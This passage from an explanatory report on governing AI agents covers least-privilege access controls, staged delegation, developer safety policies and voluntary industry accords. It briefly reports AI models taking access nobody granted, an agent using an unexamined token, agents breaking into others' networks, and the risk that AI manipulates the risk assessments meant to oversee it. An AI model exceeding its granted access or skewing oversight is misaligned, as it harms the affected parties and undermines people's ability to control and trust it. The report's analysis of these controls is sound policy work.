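Even then, the law sets no minimum time for a decision. The grid controller with 72 seconds for each switching action might have the training, the authority and a stop button, and the operator could argue that this was enough. Much will depend on whether regulators judge the system by its design or by how often its overseers catch mistakes.

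### Limits on access to critical resources

Critical resources need standing limits on access because an AI system can hold an administrator account for years, whereas it makes an irreversible decision once. The usual starting point is least privilege, a long-established computer security principle under which each person or program gets only the access its task needs.

*Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) builds this principle into a framework with three parts. The deployment context is what the system is for and where it runs. Affordances are its means of affecting the world, such as an email account. Permissions are what people have authorised it to do with those means. For each affordance, an organisation should ask whether the task needs it, then consider every action it could make possible, before deciding what to permit. The token the PocketOS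 agent found was an affordance nobody had examined this way.

Stix and colleagues chose these three factors because institutions can control them now, whereas nobody yet understands well which abilities or tendencies would lead a model to escape control. Limits on access also help when a system with good goals malfunctions. But Stix and colleagues left gradual disempowerment out of the framework because they considered it too uncertain for their method, so an organisation could follow every step and still lose the staff who know how to work without the system.

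Suppose a company receives 200 invoices a day and has an AI agent pay them, using the accounting system, the company's email and its bank account. With full access to all three, the agent could pay anyone any amount, and one convincing forgery might be enough to make it do so. The company therefore sets four controls that work together.

| Control | Setting | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
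| Least privilege | The agent can pay suppliers on a list but cannot edit the list | Payments to a stranger's account |
| Spending limits | $1,000 per payment and $50,000 per day | One huge mistake or a flood of small ones |
| Separation of duties | One employee edits the list and another approves larger payments | One person or system inventing a supplier and paying it |
| Delay | Money leaves the bank the next morning | Mistakes becoming final before anyone sees them |

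If 180 of the invoices are under $1,000 and average $250, the agent pays about $45,000 a day without staff approval. At ten minutes each, staff need three hours and twenty minutes to approve the other 20, compared with over 33 hours to check all 200. The daily limit also caps how much a faulty agent could misspend before anyone noticed. If staff compare payments with deliveries once a week, that is $250,000 over five working days. A daily comparison cuts it to $50,000, and a comparison before the money leaves could prevent nearly all of it.

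The controls still have gaps. A supplier on the list could split a $9,000 bill into ten bills of $900 to avoid human approval, so the company would also need to limit the total paid to each supplier. And if a second AI agent took over approving larger payments, the separation could give less protection than it appears to, because the same forgery might fool both agents.

Staged delegation gives the agent more permissions as it proves reliable. It might draft payments for a month, then pay bills of up to $250, and later bills of up to $1,000. Twenty working days would produce 4,000 drafts. If none had a serious error, a standard statistical rule (three divided by the number of trials) would give 95% confidence that the serious error rate was below 0.075%. At 180 payments a day, that could still mean a wrong payment about once a week. A month without errors also reveals little about how well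 the agent detects forgery if nobody attempted it during that month.

From outside, staged delegation looks almost the same as the gradual delegation that Shu and Wei warn about. The difference is whether people can return to an earlier stage and sometimes do. Making each permission expire after six months unless a manager renews it can help, because authority then returns to staff by default. But if a manager renews forty permissions in one afternoon, renewal has become another routine sign-off.

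*Intelligent AI Delegation*, a proposal from Google DeepMind researchers, argues that controls should vary with the task. Work that is easy to check and undo needs less oversight than making a financial trade or deleting a database. The paper also borrows the idea of a "zone of indifference" from research on organisations, which is the range of orders a subordinate carries out without thinking about them. In a long chain of agents, this indifference lets a mistake pass through many agents. For example, if a purchasing agent wrongly reports that a supplier has changed its bank account, an unquestioning invoice agent passes the new details on to whoever edits the supplier list. The paper proposes that agents should stop and question an instruction that is technically allowed but doubtful in context.

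Government guidance on agents gives similar advice but is mostly voluntary. Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (January 2026) advises organisations to restrict an agent's tools and data and to require human approval at important points, such as before an irreversible action. The US government has asked outsiders how to secure agents. CNAS's response, *Recommendations for Securing and Promoting AI Agents* (2026), points out that access control is an old problem, but organisations must now trust an agent's judgement as well as its execution. It says they lack mature frameworks for this.

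### Limits on self-expansion

Several AI companies publish documents on how their models should behave. In its constitution for Claude, released in January 2026, Anthropic tells the model not to seek "to gain or maintain power in unauthorized ways". OpenAI's Model Spec bars its models from adopting goals of their own, such as avoiding shutdown or "accumulating compute, data, credentials, or other resources". Microsoft followed in September 2026 with a code of conduct that covers the chain of command and guardrails for agents, according to *Microsoft AI Code of Conduct Sets Cyberattack Boundaries* (Kovacs, 2026).

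Only the developer can enforce these documents, mainly through training, and they work only as well as the training does. In 2026, models from both Anthropic and OpenAI took access that nobody had granted them. The word "unauthorized" also leaves a gap, because a system that asks a busy manager for one more permission every week, and gets it, gains power while fully complying with the rule.

The law offers little help when an agent breaks into somebody else's computers, because hacking law assumes that a person intended the break-in (Sokhansanj, 2026, *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?*). Lawmakers and legal experts are debating whether to use the existing US computer crime act, consumer protection rules or new laws, and current law may give no clear answer (Johnson, 2026, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*). If nobody at a company meant its agent to attack a hospital's network,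 prosecutors could find it hard to charge anyone, even if better access limits would have prevented the attack.

Rules about better successors come mostly from the developers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets a threshold for automated research, which the company meets if a model could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. The company also meets it if there is a "dramatic acceleration", meaning that it observes or expects AI progress at double the normal rate, plausibly in large part because AI is doing the research, with even faster progress likely to follow.

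Doubling the rate of progress is a demanding standard because gains in AI multiply. Suppose that in a normal year computing power grows threefold and algorithms become three times as efficient, so the combined gain is ninefold. Two such years give a gain of 9 × 9, or 81-fold. Under the policy, the rate of progress has doubled when a developer achieves that gain in one year. Researchers who produce twice as much work may fall well short of this.

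On 10 November 2026, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that the company based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, the company had written, with some uncertainty, that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold by itself. The two statements are compatible because the filing concerns where the company's research is heading rather than a single model.

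A threshold that counts expectations is sensible because by the time faster progress shows up in benchmark scores, the research behind it is finished. In October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a major acceleration until afterwards, and a week later it added that this had already happened. The disadvantage is that outsiders cannot check Anthropic's forecasts, which it redacted from METR's assessment.

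Meeting the threshold does not require the company to stop or slow down. Its main plans are to keep central records of all critical AI development and search them for problems, run ambitious security projects, test its models' behaviour systematically, and publish risk reports that an outside expert reviews. These measures could help managers keep effective authority over research that AI increasingly carries out. But the company intends to use AI to search the records, including for bad behaviour by AI. The policy's recommendations for the industry acknowledge that by then AI systems might produce much of the analysis behind a risk assessment and might be able to manipulate it.

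Another Anthropic filing comes closer to a direct limit. According to 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛*, the company wrote in early November that it had no plans to let Claude design and build new frontier models without substantive human oversight and understanding, even if that became technically possible. It was considering changes to its policy to preserve human control. This statement of current plans is weaker than a prohibition, but it concerns the right decision, which is who controls the design of the next model.

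The White House accord of 29 September 2026 applies to six companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), companies should have four layers of oversight: internal controls, a team that checks those controls, an independent external auditor, and a committee of independent directors that oversees the rest. The commitment most relevant to self-expansion is that models should not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".

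The four layers are a form of separation of duties, since the people who run the controls would not be the only ones to judge them. But the accord creates no legal requirements, and each company hires its own auditor. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that President Trump called it "morally binding", while Anthropic's Dario Amodei called it only "a start". In December, the companies agreed to hire auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

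Public opinion may be the main source of pressure to comply with the accord. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) cites a September poll in which 73% of Americans worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. But voters and customers can punish a breach only if they hear about it, so this pressure depends heavily on what the auditors publish.

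### Whether voluntary rules last

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* is the best test so far of whether a company will keep a rule that becomes expensive. Under earlier versions, a model that crossed a capability threshold needed stricter safeguards before release. If the company could not provide them, it would have to hold the model back or pause training, whatever its competitors did. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped that unconditional promise. It now separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and will not commit to following the recommendations by itself.

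Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. Its thresholds had proved ambiguous, because tests often could not show whether a model had crossed one. The political climate had turned against regulation. And one company alone might be unable to provide some of the safeguards needed at higher levels. For example, RAND had judged that the strictest level of security for a model's weights was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

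The company also argued that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do research at the frontier. A firm that keeps human review while its rival drops it is in the same position. Anthropic promises to follow its stricter recommendations if it is confident that the other relevant developers are doing the same. That works only if each developer can verify what the others do.

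An obvious criticism is that a promise to stop is useful only if it holds when stopping would hurt the company. Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen", so it gave up the promise before competition had forced the choice. Chris Painter, METR's policy director, who had seen an early draft, told *Time* magazine that without fixed thresholds, danger could rise slowly without any single moment setting off an alarm. Handing decisions to AI systems gradually creates the same problem.

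*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post that supports the thinking behind the change, replies that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions warned it might drop key commitments if rivals did not adopt similar ones. This is a fair answer to the charge of breaking a contract, but it also means the strict version was never as firm as many readers believed. Anthropic had published nine versions by July 2026, five of them that year. Most of the revisions may have been improvements, but a policy cannot bind a company very tightly if the company can rewrite it every few weeks.

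The policy did change the company's behavior while compliance was manageable. Anthropic credits it with the safeguards against chemical and biological weapons that it introduced in May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within months of the first version. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company also met a newer goal, for finding weaknesses in its own safeguards, almost three months early, though the company graded the result itself. The record suggests that voluntary rules can speed up safety work a company is willing to do, but may not stop it from doing something its rivals are doing.

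Laws can preserve part of a voluntary rule after a company drops it. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties if they don't. Anthropic meets this requirement through a separate compliance document, and developers largely decide what their frameworks contain, so the law doesn't force the company to restore its old promise to pause.

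### The price of strict limits

Strict limits take staff time. In the invoice example, if that time costs $60 an hour, approving 20 large payments a day at 10 minutes each costs $200, or about $50,000 over 250 working days. The approvals pay for themselves if they prevent $50,000 of losses a year. If approvers catch only half of the bad payments, those payments would have to total $100,000 a year for the approvals to break even. A company can check its past losses to decide whether the approvals are worthwhile. An electricity grid or a nuclear command has no comparable record of the losses that matter most, so nobody can do the same calculation there with any confidence.

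Limits can also lead to worse decisions. If an AI system chooses better than the staff who can overrule it, every mistaken refusal does harm, and in a hospital a patient could die. This applies mostly to rules that make a person decide each case again. A spending limit or a restricted supplier list reduces the damage a bad choice can do without interfering with the agent's ordinary choices. Rules like these should usually come first, with human approval kept for the few actions that remain dangerous.

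Losing to rivals is the hardest drawback to avoid, because the risk grows with each competitor that accepts fewer limits. The risk is much smaller where one rule binds everyone in a market. Once Article 14 applies, a company that sells high-risk systems in the EU will not be able to legally undercut a more careful competitor by leaving out the means of oversight. No such rule covers rival armies, or AI developers in countries that do not trust one another.

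Having no limits also has drawbacks. CNAS expects that without good security frameworks, organisations will either be too cautious to adopt agents or adopt them unchecked until a serious breach forces a disruptive correction. On this view, some early limits would let companies use agents more, because managers can delegate to a system if the company could recover from its worst mistake. *Intelligent AI Delegation* says that careful monitoring of high-stakes work may sometimes cost so much that employing a person is cheaper.

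The strongest evidence that limits work comes from technical limits on single agents. In tests, for example, a coding agent stopped overstepping its limits when researchers wrote them clearly into its instructions. Much less is known about how well limits work across whole institutions. Article 14's main duties have not taken effect, the accord's auditors have barely started work, and the nuclear rules have never been tested in a crisis where AI supplied the warning. There is also no good evidence on whether organisations with strict access limits suffer fewer serious losses over several years than similar organisations without them, or whether they loosen the limits as trust grows.

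Regulators could collect some of this evidence before December 2027 by running planted-error tests at grid operators and hospitals that volunteer, and varying how much time reviewers get. The results would help regulators set the minimum number of seconds per decision and the maximum number of decisions per shift for effective oversight.
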